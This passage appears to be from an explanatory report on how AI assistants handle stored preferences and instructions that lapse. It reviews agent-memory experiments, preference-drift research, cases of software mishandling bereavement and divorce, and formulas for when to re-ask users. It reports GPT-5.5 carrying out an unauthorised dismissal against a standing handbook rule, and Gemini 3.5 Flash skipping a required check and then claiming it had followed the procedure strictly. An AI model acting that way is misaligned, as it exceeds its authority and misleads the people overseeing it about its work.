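Once an agent had seen the withdrawal, it nearly always acted on it. In the main run, agents that chose to read the discount's record made the right decision in 32 of 32 episodes, compared with 2 of 118 for agents that read other records. Nakayashiki then kept the limit at two records but supplied the discount's record as one of them, and correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Across all the runs, this change raised the share of correct decisions by 61 to 89 percentage points. When the prohibition was still valid,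 reading its record made almost no difference to the original six models.

These agents therefore followed a rule that no longer held mainly because they used their checks on other things. They looked up the prohibition in about one in five episodes. When Nakayashiki rewrote the same memory without the prohibition, they looked it up in about two in three.

Nakayashiki does not establish why this happens, but notes that it fits what psychologists call the positive-test strategy, in which people test an idea by looking where they expect it to be confirmed. His earlier work found that agents mostly check the memories that support the plan they already have. A prohibition rules out an option before planning begins, so the final plan doesn't use that option, and checking the memories that support the plan never leads the agent to recheck the prohibition. An assistant arranging the woman's week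 would check whether the room is free on Thursday but not whether the 10 o'clock rule still holds, because no meeting on its list depends on that rule being wrong.

Letting agents read more records largely removes the problem in this small store. Agents looked up the prohibition in 5 per cent of episodes when they could read one record, 17 per cent with two, 42 per cent with three and 89 per cent with four. Random choice would give 67 per cent with four, so the agents were not avoiding the prohibition, but they seldom chose it when they could read only one or two records. An assistant with hundreds of stored entries and a few seconds to answer is closer to that situation.

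Putting the date of the latest source record beside every memory had no measurable effect on which memories the agents chose to check. The agents could see that three of the six records had changed, but not whether the changes mattered. A one-sentence instruction to favour memories that state a limit on an option under consideration worked much better. In a store with three such limits, one of them outdated, it raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. However, the outdated limit was always the one on the tempting option, and in a store with many limits that still hold, agents following the instruction could use up their checks on those.

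The archive in these tests also held a record of the withdrawal, which an agent could retrieve with one request. A business may keep such records, but the woman's assistant has none for the rule about mornings, so it would need to ask her whether the rule still holds.

### Requirements that outlive their withdrawal

AI agents sometimes act on an instruction even after the user has explicitly withdrawn it, which should be an easy case. Zhu (2026) tested this in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* with programming tasks in which a user asked for extra helper functions with particular names and later withdrew one of the requests. A separate program checked whether the finished code contained the unwanted function. In some cases the function appeared right beside a comment that it had been removed.

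Qwen3-8B, a small model, still followed the withdrawn requirement in 1.1 per cent of cases when the conversation contained two such requirements, 23.8 per cent when it contained five, and 40.3 per cent when it contained eight. More conversation after the withdrawal didn't raise the error rate. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never made the error in about 600 attempts each, so this is probably a problem for small models that have to distinguish many similar rules. A product that uses a small model to save money could still have this problem.

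Zhu compared several remedies in a test where the small model made the error in 13.5 per cent of cases. Adding a sentence saying that the requirement no longer applied reduced the rate to 8.7 per cent, whereas an irrelevant sentence of similar length had no detectable effect. A sentence telling the model what to do instead reduced the rate to 4.7 per cent. Rewriting the conversation as a list of the requirements still in force eliminated the error, but the checker couldn't read the format of 6 per cent of the resulting programs, compared with 0.2 per cent before.

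This suggests that deleting a rule from an instruction file is safer than adding a line below to cancel it, at least with a weaker model. The experiment used single conversations about code, and Zhu wrote the scripts in Chinese, so it is weak evidence about preferences that an assistant reloads each morning.

### Live rules that fade

Models sometimes keep following old rules, but in other experiments they also stopped following rules that were still in force. A developer therefore can't fix both errors just by making assistants drop rules more readily.

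In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules near the start of a long technical conversation and later checked whether they still followed them. Some rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, while others banned something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but its compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 73 per cent of trials at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25.

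Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay and requirements persist, but his figures for individual rules don't all fit that pattern. Mistral also began to break a ban on code blocks, yet it kept to a ban on the word "however" at least 90 per cent of the time. Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag even at the fifth turn. Gemma 4, a Google model, broke almost no rules at any conversation length. The bans that failed may be those that go against a strong habit of the model, and the last request in each trial was for a detailed report, which encourages bullet points. Gamage also considers a simpler explanation for why requirements last, which he cannot exclude. Each reply that contains the incident number gives the model an example to copy in the next one, and avoiding a bullet point provides no such visible example.

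Gamage's remedy is to repeat the prohibitions every few turns. If a rule has lapsed, repeating it would keep the assistant following it when it should stop. Assistants that reload an instruction file at the start of each session already do something similar, so a prohibition could weaken during a long session and return at full strength in the next, whether or not anyone still needs it.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer sets of rules. In each of its 65 tasks, an agent does routine office work in a fictional company, with email, a calendar and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The agent passes only if it does everything the handbook requires and nothing it forbids. The best of 30 configurations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2 per cent of trials. This standard is strict, because tasks have nearly 13 criteria on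 average. When the researchers allowed one failed criterion, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 21.9 to about 46 per cent.

In one task, the handbook lets only two named people authorise a dismissal, and a vice-president who is neither of them emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. In every trial the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 followed this recent, specific message over the standing rule, which was still valid, and carried out the dismissal. In one trial, it did so after searching for the required authorisation and finding none.

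In another task, the handbook's author has changed part of a procedure by email, and an agent that follows the old text fails. The emails in the two tasks look alike but differ in whether the sender has the authority to change the rule. An assistant that always followed the latest message would pass the second task but dismiss the employee in the first.

The handbooks also contain expiry rules. One rule requires laboratory results to be no more than six months old before the agent may send a treatment request to an insurer. In the test case, the result was one day too old, and the date was in the file's name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

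## How fast do people's preferences change?

Two studies appear to give opposite answers. *SIFT* (Dabriwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the search filters that Airbnb guests used in two separate twelve-month periods, and found that the most-used filter changed for 60 to 65 per cent of guests. *Trait, Not State* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) followed people who highlight web articles on the site Glasp. A profile built from a reader's first six months picked out that person's reading 6 to 12 months later about as well as it had in the first month.

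Both results can be right, because neither measures how likely a preference is to stop being true within a year. To measure that, researchers would have to record a preference, wait, and ask the person whether it still holds. Most of the data instead comes from recommender systems, which record what people click, play, rate or buy.

### Three kinds of change in Netflix ratings

Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed more than 100 million dated ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. If a customer gives fewer stars than before, the film may have gone out of favour, the customer may have become a harsher marker, or the customer's taste may have changed. The model gives each possibility its own term:

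predicted rating = μ + *b*ᵢ(*t*) + *b*ᵤ(*t*) + *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ(*t*)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, *b*ᵢ(*t*) is how far film *i* is rated above or below that average at time *t*, and *b*ᵤ(*t*) is how generously user *u* rates at that time. The last term measures how well the film matches the user's tastes by multiplying a list of numbers describing the film, such as how much action it has, by a list of how much the user likes each feature at time *t*. The film's list has no *t* because the film's features don't change.

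In Koren's example, the average movie rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a critical user called Joe rates movies 0.3 below average, so his predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 before considering his taste. To extend the example over time, suppose that Joe's liking for romances adds 0.4, making 4.3, and that three years later *Titanic* is rated only 0.3 above average and Joe rates movies 0.6 below. The prediction is then 3.7 + 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.8, which is half a star lower even though Joe likes romances as much as before.

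Koren measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, roughly the size of a typical miss in stars, with large misses counting for more. A model with only the first three terms, all fixed in time, had an error of 0.9799. Letting each film's standing change over time lowered the error to 0.9771, and adding a gradual drift in each user's generosity lowered it to 0.9731. A separate adjustment for each user on each day lowered it to 0.9605. About two-thirds of the improvement came from effects that lasted a single day. These could come from the user's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another household member using the account.

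With the taste term included, modelling time reduced the error of the largest model by 1.3 per cent, from 0.8911 to 0.8799. That was a large gain for this dataset. A model that allowed for time and used 10 numbers per film was more accurate than a basic one that used 200. But the gain reflects all three kinds of change, so it doesn't show how much anyone's taste changed.

Koren also tried giving ratings less weight as they aged, which is close to what some assistants do with old memories. Predictions were best without this decay, even though users did change. Old ratings still contained some information about the user, and they helped the model learn which films go together. An assistant with notes on one person would get only the first benefit. In a different model, Koren kept every rating for learning but let an old rating's influence on a new prediction fade at a rate fitted to each user.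 Together with film and user averages that changed over time, this reduced the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885. An assistant could likewise keep an old entry with its date and decide how much to trust it when it becomes relevant.

### Long records of music and reading

In *Soundtracks of Our Lives*, Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues (2025) studied listening on Last.fm, a service that logs the music people play. The data covers 15 years, more than 40,000 users and over half a billion plays, according to an announcement of the study (University of Primorska, 2025). Younger users listened broadly to current popular music, while older users had more personal habits. This difference between ages can't be converted into a yearly rate of change.

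*Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019) used streaming data to compare people who had moved to another state with those who had not. The movers' tastes still resembled those of their old home state and had shifted only slightly, if at all, towards the new one. Listeners of all ages mostly streamed current music, but they also especially liked music released when they were between 10 and 20. A person's playlist can therefore change every month even if part of their taste is decades old.

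Among these studies, the one on Glasp comes closest to measuring a half-life. Nakayashiki and Watanabe built a fixed profile of each reader from up to 20 documents from the reader's first six months. They then mixed documents the reader later highlighted with documents that people with similar interests highlighted in the same period, and measured how highly the profile ranked the reader's own choices. They subtracted the score that other readers' profiles achieved on the same list to get the profile's advantage, which was 0.188 in the first month, 0.180 after 6 to 12 months and 0.136 after more than two years.

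Readers who stay for years may be unusually steady, so the researchers also compared each reader with themselves over time. After 6 to 12 months, readers had kept 100 per cent of the initial advantage (margin of error 85 to 118 per cent). After two years the estimate was 83 per cent, but it was based on only 65 people and was less certain (60 to 109 per cent). Tastes did change a little, as a profile from the older half of a reader's history performed 91 per cent as well as one from the recent half.

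The readers were heavy users, about one in 472 of the accounts sampled, and the researchers work for the company that runs the site. A profile also averages over many interests, so it can keep working after a reader drops one, whereas an assistant that stored that one interest as a preference would be wrong.

### What else moves the numbers

A change in a guest's top Airbnb filter doesn't necessarily mean that a preference has lapsed, because the top filter depends on the trip. Dabriwal and colleagues mention a guest who never used the crib filter for a year and then used it more than any other. Other guests began to ask for more bedrooms, probably because more people were travelling. These guests' circumstances had changed, but nothing suggests that their taste in accommodation had. Someone who searches only a few times a year could also have a new top filter by chance. If every change did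 mean a lapsed preference, and the two Airbnb periods were consecutive, the half-life would be under nine months. An assistant that relied on this figure would discard half of a guest's stored preferences before the next summer holiday.

What companies offer also changes, so Nakayashiki and Watanabe drew the competing documents from the same months. This kept a year full of articles on a new subject from looking like a change in the reader. They could not separate what readers chose from what readers happened to see, so a person whose feeds keep supplying the same topics will look stable.

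Average ratings can also change without any change in taste, because recommendations improve or people use the rating scale differently. The average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 to above 3.6 stars in early 2004. Koren used a model to attribute part of the rise to a better match between customers and films, at a time when Netflix's suggestions drove 60 per cent of rentals, and part to a sudden shift in how people used the stars. He suggests that new labels for the stars might explain that shift.

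Researchers also use the word "drift" for different things. *MEMOIR* (2026) calculates three measures from Amazon reviews: how far the mix of product categories shifts, how much a person's average rating varies, and what share of items the person has not reviewed before. Someone who reviews a new detective novel every month scores high on the last measure without any change in taste. In *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), people more interested in unfamiliar music had more varied preferences, but not noticeably less stable ones. Exploration can also be temporary. *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration* (2023) links it to breaks in routine and measures it against what the listener played in the previous half-year, so a few unusual weeks would register as a large distance from past listening.

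Some of the newest figures do not measure how people's preferences change. *PEARL* (2026) tests a learning method on users of whom 75 per cent change their preferences, but the researchers chose that percentage and produced the change by gradually reversing users' likes and dislikes. *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a 21.6 per cent improvement in one accuracy measure on a video dataset. It attributes its larger gains to "stronger preference drift or noisier histories", so those gains do not necessarily reflect changing preferences.

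### Moving home and changing job

Changes in people's circumstances are easier to count. In the US Census Bureau's 2022 American Community Survey, about one person in eight had lived at a different address a year earlier. If everyone moves at the same constant rate *h*, the share who don't move in a year is e^(−*h*), so *h* = −ln(7/8), or about 0.134 a year (roughly 1.1 per cent a month). A stored preference that depends entirely on a person's address, such as which gym is closest, would have a half-life of 0.693 / 0.134, or a little over five years.

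In January 2024, the median US employee had been with the same employer for 3.9 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If we again assume a constant rate, and a workforce of steady size, *h* is 0.693 / 3.9, or about 0.18 a year, so about one employee in six leaves within a year.

The rate varies between people. Young renters move far more often than older homeowners, so a five-year half-life would be too long for renters and too short for homeowners. These rates also measure how often events happen, and an event affects only some preferences. After a move, the old commute is out of date, but the movers in the streaming study mostly kept their taste in music.

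### Do people expect to change?

Users may underestimate how much their preferences will change, so a developer who asks them how long each preference will last, instead of estimating these rates, has a reason to doubt the answers. In six studies with more than 19,000 participants, *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) found that people expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing.

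Researchers asked 7,130 adults to name their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. Some participants said whether each had been different ten years earlier, and others predicted whether each would be different in ten years. People aged 30, for example, expected fewer changes over the next decade than people aged 40 reported over the previous one. In a smaller study, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play within the next week.

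*The "end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett, 2013) objects that Quoidbach and colleagues did not follow anyone over time, so people looking back may have misremembered. The researchers had tried to limit this by asking about simple facts, such as a best friend's name. Jarrett also considers the concert comparison unfair, because people know what their old favourite band has done since, and may have disliked its later albums or already seen it several times.

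The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which the journalist David Berreby describes. Suppose each of five preferences has a 30 per cent chance of changing. The best guess for each one is "the same", yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. So someone who answers "the same" five times may have no illusion. The supplement to the 2013 paper partly supports this objection. Participants had answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two categories. When all four points were used, the difference between predicted and reported change remained, but the standardised effect fell from 0.19 to 0.06.

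Later studies did follow the same people over time. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) surveyed 155 young adults a year apart and another 203 four months apart. On average, participants predicted less change in their personality, values and test performance than later occurred, mostly because they did not foresee getting worse. Part of this gap may be noise, since someone who answers an imprecise questionnaire twice will seem to have changed even if they haven't. A ten-question personality test, which was more reliable than the five-question version, was the only measure that did not fit the overall pattern.

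Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same survey depending on how they count change. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) found that Americans in a long-running survey underestimated how much their life satisfaction would change. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) used the same survey but counted individuals, and found that only 36 per cent had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. People could still have underestimated change on average if those who expected too little were further off.

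None of these follow-up studies tested preferences such as food or music, and none asked people to put an end date on an instruction. Still, if people get the date wrong, they will probably set it too late or not set one, which would leave more outdated rules in force. When a user guesses how long a taste will last, an assistant could treat that guess as the latest time to ask again. It has less reason to doubt a date that comes from a calendar, because the user doesn't have to predict how they will change. The woman with the 10 o'clock rule, for example, knows that her child leaves the school in July.

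Ellenberg's arithmetic also applies to stored preferences. If a user has 20, each with a 10 per cent chance of lapsing within a year, it is sensible to keep each one, but about two will probably have lapsed by the end of the year.

### From quick to slow

The table lists preferences from the fastest-changing to the slowest. The order of the middle rows is partly a guess, because the studies used different measures and different people.

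| Kind of preference | How long it seems to last | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mood, and how generously someone rates | Often a day | Measured in ratings by Koren, who could not separate mood from shared accounts |
| What someone needs from a trip | Often different the next year | Measured by Dabriwal and colleagues, with changes of circumstance and chance mixed in |
| Rules about a routine, such as "no meetings before 10" | Months to a few years, until the routine ends | Guess |
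| Preferences that depend on an employer or address | Half-lives of about four and five years | Calculated from official figures, assuming constant rates and that the preference ends with the job or home |
| Subjects someone reads about | No detectable loss in a year, perhaps a sixth after two | Measured by Nakayashiki and Watanabe among heavy users, for whole profiles |
| Broad taste in music | Partly since adolescence | Measured in streaming data, without a half-life |
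| Religious or moral rules about food | Decades | Guess |

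## What happens when a death, a breakup or another life event goes unreported?

A life event, such as a death, separation, move, illness or job change, alters many preferences at once. A separation can put a person's address, emergency contact, holiday plans and shared calendar out of date within a week. It can also change a rule without ending it. If the woman who keeps her mornings free for the school run separated from her husband, she might take the child only every other week, and "no meetings before 10" would apply only in those weeks.

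An average lapse rate doesn't show whether preferences lapse together. In the earlier example, the user has 20 stored preferences, each with a 10 per cent chance of lapsing within a year. If they lapse independently, at least one will lapse in most years. If all 20 depend on the user's marriage, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all lapse within a year and otherwise none do. In that case, an assistant that finds one outdated preference should doubt the other 19.

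People going through a bereavement, a breakup or another life event have little reason to tell software about it. They tell their family and their employer, and perhaps post the news online. The software may have the news in its data but still treat it as just another popular post.

### A year's most popular picture

In December 2014, Facebook invited users to share a Year in Review, an album that software assembled from their most popular posts. Eric Meyer, a web consultant whose young daughter Rebecca had died that year, avoided making one. On Christmas Eve, Facebook showed him a preview anyway, with Rebecca's picture on a festive background under the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!"

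Facebook's software chose pictures by how many people had responded to them, without any information about why. Meyer (2014), in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, points out that a picture can collect likes because it is hilarious or because it is heartbreaking. The software failed because it was built on the general assumption that people enjoy seeing their most popular pictures again, which his daughter's death had made untrue for him. He had given Facebook no instruction that could lapse.

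Other services made the same assumption. In *Well, That Escalated Quickly* (2014), Meyer describes a cheerful report from ThinkUp, a service that analyses social media accounts, about his "most popular shared link" on Twitter. The link led to Rebecca's obituary. WTKR (2014) quotes a journalist whose Year in Review highlighted a post about a friend's death, although the words "killed" and "sad day" in the post would have been enough of a warning.

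### Advertisements after a stillbirth

Gillian Brockell, a video editor at *The Washington Post*, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in November 2018. Advertisers already knew about the pregnancy because she had used the hashtag #30weekspregnant on Instagram and clicked on advertisements for maternity wear. There were also signs that something had gone wrong. CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies when baby ads continued* quotes her asking whether the companies had not seen her search for "baby not moving". Her full letter, in The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth Captures How Painful Social Media* (2018), also mentions three days of silence, an announcement containing the word "stillborn" and her friends' teardrop emoticons.

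The baby advertisements continued. Brockell clicked to say she didn't want to see them and, when asked why, answered "It's not relevant to me". She then received advertisements for nursing bras and for DVDs about getting a baby to sleep through the night. In BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*, she says she had wanted the software to register the end of her pregnancy, but "it seemed what it learned was that I had delivered".

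Brockell could see only the advertisements, so she had to infer what her click had done. Some of them might have come anyway, because companies also sell strollers to people who are still pregnant. But her answer was ambiguous whatever the software did with it, because pregnancy advertisements stop being relevant after a healthy birth as well as after a stillbirth, and healthy births are far more common.

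Experian, a credit-monitoring company, also emailed her to finish registering her child for lifetime credit tracking, though she had never started. Even if Facebook had interpreted her click correctly, Experian's records would still have been wrong. A person with several assistants and shopping accounts would likewise have to report a death to each of them.

### How ex-partners resurface

*Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?* (Pinter, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 19 Facebook users in the United States, aged 19 to 46. It describes in detail how upsetting content about an ex-partner reached them, between six days and five years after the breakup. All of them had volunteered because such content had upset them, so the study can't show how common this is.

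Ten participants came across painful memories in On This Day, a feature that shows users what they posted on the same date in earlier years. One man saw an old message in which his ex-wife called him the best husband ever. It was a happy post judged by its likes or kind words, and he would probably have been glad to see it before the divorce. Another man had deleted everything he could find about his relationship, but the feature still showed him items he hadn't seen on his timeline.

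Eleven people had upsetting encounters in places they shared with the ex-partner's contacts, such as the comments under a mutual friend's picture. One woman blocked her ex-husband, his family and their mutual friends, but Facebook then suggested his new girlfriend's relatives as friends. Another deleted or hid her photographs of an ex-boyfriend, but her relatives still had some on their pages. When she removed her name from those, the relatives asked why she was angry with them.

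Pinter and colleagues call these leftover connections the "social periphery". Facebook can store a couple as a single link between two people, which one click removes, but the in-laws, shared groups and photographs remain. If a mutual friend posts a picture of the ex-partner without tagging him, a filter that searches for his name will miss it. The knock-on conflicts in *STALE* pose the same difficulty for an assistant, because the outdated entry is about a different subject from the news.

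Removing all of these connections would also have been wrong for many participants. Only four of the 19 used the unfriend or block features, and seven stayed Facebook friends with the ex-partner. A man whose marriage had lasted 13 years learned during his interview that he could keep his ex-wife out of On This Day. He hesitated, because some of the memories were good and he still liked her aunt and uncle. Some laws automatically end a former spouse's rights under a will on divorce, but an assistant could not use a similar rule to determine which photographs this man wanted to keep.

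### A trip with an estranged wife

Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, had told AI chatbots about his wife and three children. After he and his wife separated, he had to tell the chatbot about the separation so that it would leave her out of a future trip, according to Hindustan Times. The chatbot then started bringing up the divorce when he discussed other things. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested the divorce might be stretching him thin. When he complained about a frustrating day at work, it again traced his stress to the divorce.

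These are separate faults. The chatbot planned the trip around his wife because it was still relying on a marriage that had ended, which was a missed expiry. Its remarks about his schedule came from overusing a new and correct fact. Immediately replacing "married" with "separated" in memory would have corrected the trip plan, but might have made the remarks more frequent. Deleting the record of the divorce could stop the remarks, but if "has a wife" were still in an old chat, the chatbot might include her in the next itinerary.

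Del Rosario wanted the chatbot to use the fact without always talking about it. He still liked that it remembered his children's car seats on a road trip, and he said it felt good "to be seen". A record could have separate permissions for using the fact in a plan and for raising it in conversation. His own, cruder solution was to use different chatbots for different parts of his life and an anonymous mode for anything sensitive.

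Google's January 2026 announcement, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, acknowledges both faults. It warns that Gemini may struggle with relationship changes such as divorces. For "over-personalization", in which the model connects unrelated topics, it asks users to respond with a thumbs-down. But a thumbs-down is as ambiguous as Brockell's "not relevant". Del Rosario could have given one to an itinerary because it included his wife, or because it included a comment about her absence.

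### Muting, memorialising and opting out

A Facebook vice-president replied to Brockell's letter that users could already block advertisements about parenting. She had looked for that setting a few days earlier, confused by grief, and hadn't found it. It was four menus deep, and The Mighty reported that users could hide advertisements on only three topics: parenting, alcohol and pets.

Finding such a control may not help much. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) tested Meta's "See less" option on two topics, parenting and body weight control, and scored each advertisement 0, 0.5 or 1 for its relevance to the participant's topic. People who had used the option went on seeing related advertisements at a similar rate to people who had not. The scoring was broad, counting exercise equipment towards body weight control and toys towards parenting, so the option might still have removed some of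 the most direct advertisements, though a bereaved parent would probably notice the ones for toys.

*Targeted advertising and how to stop it*, published by the Miscarriage Association, a charity, lists steps for reducing baby-related advertisements, emails and post. It suggests that people who find this too difficult ask a relative or friend to do it. If an AI assistant accepted a report of a miscarriage from a relative or friend, it would need some way to check that this person was acting for the user.

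Family or friends can report a death to Facebook and ask it to memorialise the account, which keeps the profile as a place for tributes. WHYY's *Facebook promises to stop asking you to wish Happy Birthday* says Facebook had hundreds of thousands of memorialised accounts in 2019, while a BBC report from 2016 put the number of dead users at more than 30 million. Even 900,000 memorialised accounts would be only 3 per cent of 30 million, and the other dead users' accounts could still prompt birthday reminders.

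Some families know about the form but put off filling it in. In *Making It Easier to Honor a Loved One on Facebook After They Pass Away*, Sandberg (2019) announced that Facebook was improving the AI it used to keep dead people's profiles from appearing in painful ways. Memorialising a profile can feel like a big step, she explains in a passage quoted by The Next Web, so Facebook tries to stop birthday reminders and event suggestions before anyone has taken it. The form combines stopping the reminders with memorialising the profile, but this approach separates them, so a widow can be spared the reminders without having to declare anything about her husband's account.

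Some retailers write to customers before Mother's Day and offer to leave them out of that year's promotions. Customers can accept without saying whether their mother died, they lost a child or they just dislike the emails. This works because everyone knows the date in advance. But the offer itself mentions Mother's Day, so a retailer that repeats it every year reminds the people it is trying to spare.

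ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button is closer to what Del Rosario needed, since it doesn't delete the fact. But OpenAI's instructions for the button also cover telling ChatGPT not to use the information in future responses, so a user who only wants to stop hearing about a divorce could also stop the chatbot from taking it into account. Google has a similar control, which according to Hindustan Times blocks specific information from resurfacing while leaving other personalisation on.

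### Should software guess?

Brockell wanted the companies to detect her loss. She had never asked for pregnancy advertisements. The companies had started showing them based on what they inferred from what she shared, and she argued that they should use the same method to stop. This is a strong reply to a company that objects on privacy grounds, because the company already has the searches and posts and makes money from them.

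That argument is weaker for an assistant that would have to start reading a user's email to detect a death. The conclusion the assistant draws is also more sensitive than the evidence behind it. A database entry recording a stillbirth can leak or reach another company, as news of Brockell's pregnancy somehow reached Experian. Software could reduce this risk by switching off baby advertisements without storing a reason.

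Detection will also produce false alarms. The United States has 24,000 stillbirths a year, according to Brockell's letter, or about six per thousand births. Suppose software caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of other pregnancies. For every thousand pregnancies, it would correctly flag about five stillbirths and wrongly flag about ten other pregnancies. If a flag only stops advertisements for prams, five families are spared pain and ten miss some advertising. But if it sends condolences, ten expectant mothers receive them for a loss that has not happened. In 2016 Facebook accidentally declared many living users dead, including its founder Mark Zuckerberg, and called this a "terrible error", according to WHYY.

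A correct guess can hurt too if the software responds by hiding everything. One reader who commented on Meyer's post had lost her mother in February. Her Year in Review began in the spring, with no way to add the earlier months, and she felt that Facebook had erased her loss. Another reader's review began and ended with pictures of a father who had died. It hurt, but the reader shared it because that was what the year had been like.

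Meyer preferred that software ask people whether they wanted to look back on their year, since it might never be able to detect this reliably. He thought it could easily offer a preview with no picture filled in and accept "never" as an answer. Facebook's designers invited him to talk with them in the spring of 2015, and in *A “Year in Review” Review* (2015), he called that year's version "a significant step forward".

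A question doesn't have to mention the event. Before planning Del Rosario's trip, the chatbot could have asked who was travelling. He could have answered "me and the kids", which would have corrected the plan without telling the chatbot about a divorce it could bring up later.

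## When should expiry follow the calendar, and when an event?

An assistant that asked "Who is travelling?" before every plan would become a nuisance, even though the question takes only a few seconds to answer. One that never asked would keep including an estranged wife in the plans. The assistant can instead ask at intervals or wait for a sign of change. Under time-based expiry, an instruction ends, or the principal must renew it, at a set date or age. Under event-triggered expiry, it ends or comes up for review when the software detects a particular change, such as a new address. A simple calculation shows how often to ask and how much a detector helps.

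### The best interval between questions

Let λ be the hazard rate, in lapses per year, and let *c* be the minutes of the user's attention that one question takes. *L* is the loss, in minutes per year, while the assistant follows a lapsed rule. *T* is the time between questions, in years.

Asking every *T* years costs *c*/*T* minutes a year. If a rule lapses between two questions, it does so about halfway through the interval on average, so the assistant obeys it for another *T*/2 years before the next question reveals the lapse. With λ lapses a year, this adds a loss of λ*LT*/2:

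cost per year ≈ *c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of asking and increases the loss from lapsed rules. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*L*/2, is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*L*)

Suppose λ is 0.25 a year, somewhat above the rate at which US employees leave their employers, and answering a question takes one minute. If a lapsed rule wastes 8 minutes a year, perhaps because the user keeps deleting an unwanted greeting from emails, the best interval between questions is √(2/2), or one year. If it wastes 200 minutes a year, nearly four minutes a week, the best interval is √(2/50) = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. At these intervals, the user spends as much time answering questions as she loses to lapsed rules, one minute a year on each in the first case and five in the second.

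A designer doesn't need precise figures. The recommended frequency of asking depends on the square root of λ, so an estimate of λ that is four times too high or too low leads to asking twice or half as often as the formula recommends. Either error raises the total cost by only 25 per cent. This tolerance is useful because nobody has measured λ directly for most kinds of preference.

The *T*/2 approximation works when lapses are rare compared with questions. For the 8-minute rule, the exact answer is 11.5 months if the rule ends once the assistant discovers the lapse, and 13 months if a similar rule replaces it. The approximation fails for very short-lived preferences. A user's correct answer stays correct for 1/λ years on average, so a question can save at most *L*/λ minutes. If a mood lasts a day on average, then even with *L* at 200 a question saves at most 200/365 of a minute, or about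 half a minute, which is less than the question takes. The assistant should not ask about such a preference, and probably should not store it.

Maintenance engineers solve a similar problem when a machine can fail without anyone noticing. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) weighs the costs of inspection and replacement against the cost of downtime, the period between a failure and the inspection that finds it. The model recalculates the next interval after every inspection, using the current age of each component.

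### When there is nobody to ask

An agent working overnight may have to decide without an answer, and some users ignore questions. Suppose that following a valid rule gains *B* compared with ignoring it, and following a lapsed one costs *H*. After *t* years the rule is still valid with probability e^(−λ*t*), so following it makes sense while

*B*e^(−λ*t*) > *H*(1 − e^(−λ*t*))

The two sides become equal at age *t* = ln(1 + *B*/*H*)/λ, which is when the rule should lapse silently. With λ = 0.25, that age is 2.8 years if *B* = *H*, the same as the half-life, and 9.2 years if *B* = 9*H*. The same formula, with a lapse rate of 5 per cent a month, gives the 46 months calculated earlier for the school-run rule.

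The period is much shorter when *H* exceeds *B*. A standing permission to pay a supplier's invoices may save a minute each time but do much more harm once the supplier has changed. If *H* is nine times *B*, the permission should lapse after ln(10/9)/0.25 = 0.42 years, or about five months. An allergy warning should last far longer, because ignoring a valid one could be disastrous and following an outdated one usually does little harm.

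These ages apply only when the assistant can't get an answer. An assistant that can ask about the 8-minute rule every year has no reason to wait nine years and then drop it. If the user doesn't answer, the silent-lapse formula gives a fallback date, but it doesn't determine who may act on a suspected lapse.

### How much a detector helps

A detector is any means by which the software learns of a relevant change, such as an email from a new employer. Suppose it catches most changes at once but misses a share *m*. Scheduled questions then only have to find the missed changes, which occur at a rate of *m*λ. Putting *m*λ in place of λ in the interval formula gives

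*T* = √(2*c*/*m*λ*L*)

The interval is therefore 1/√*m* times as long as it would be without a detector, where *m* is the share of changes the detector misses. If it misses a quarter of them, a yearly question becomes one every two years, and the total time lost falls from two minutes a year to one, not counting any questions the detector prompts. A detector that misses half stretches the interval only to 17 months. A detector would have to catch 99 per cent of changes to stretch it to ten years.

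Each false alarm adds at least one question. In the example, the detector saves one minute a year, but questions after real changes take up about 0.2 minutes of that, so about 0.8 false alarms a year would cancel the benefit. For the 200-minute rule, the limit is nearly five. These limits are slightly too low, because the user's answer after a false alarm still confirms the rule, and the assistant can restart the timer from that date.

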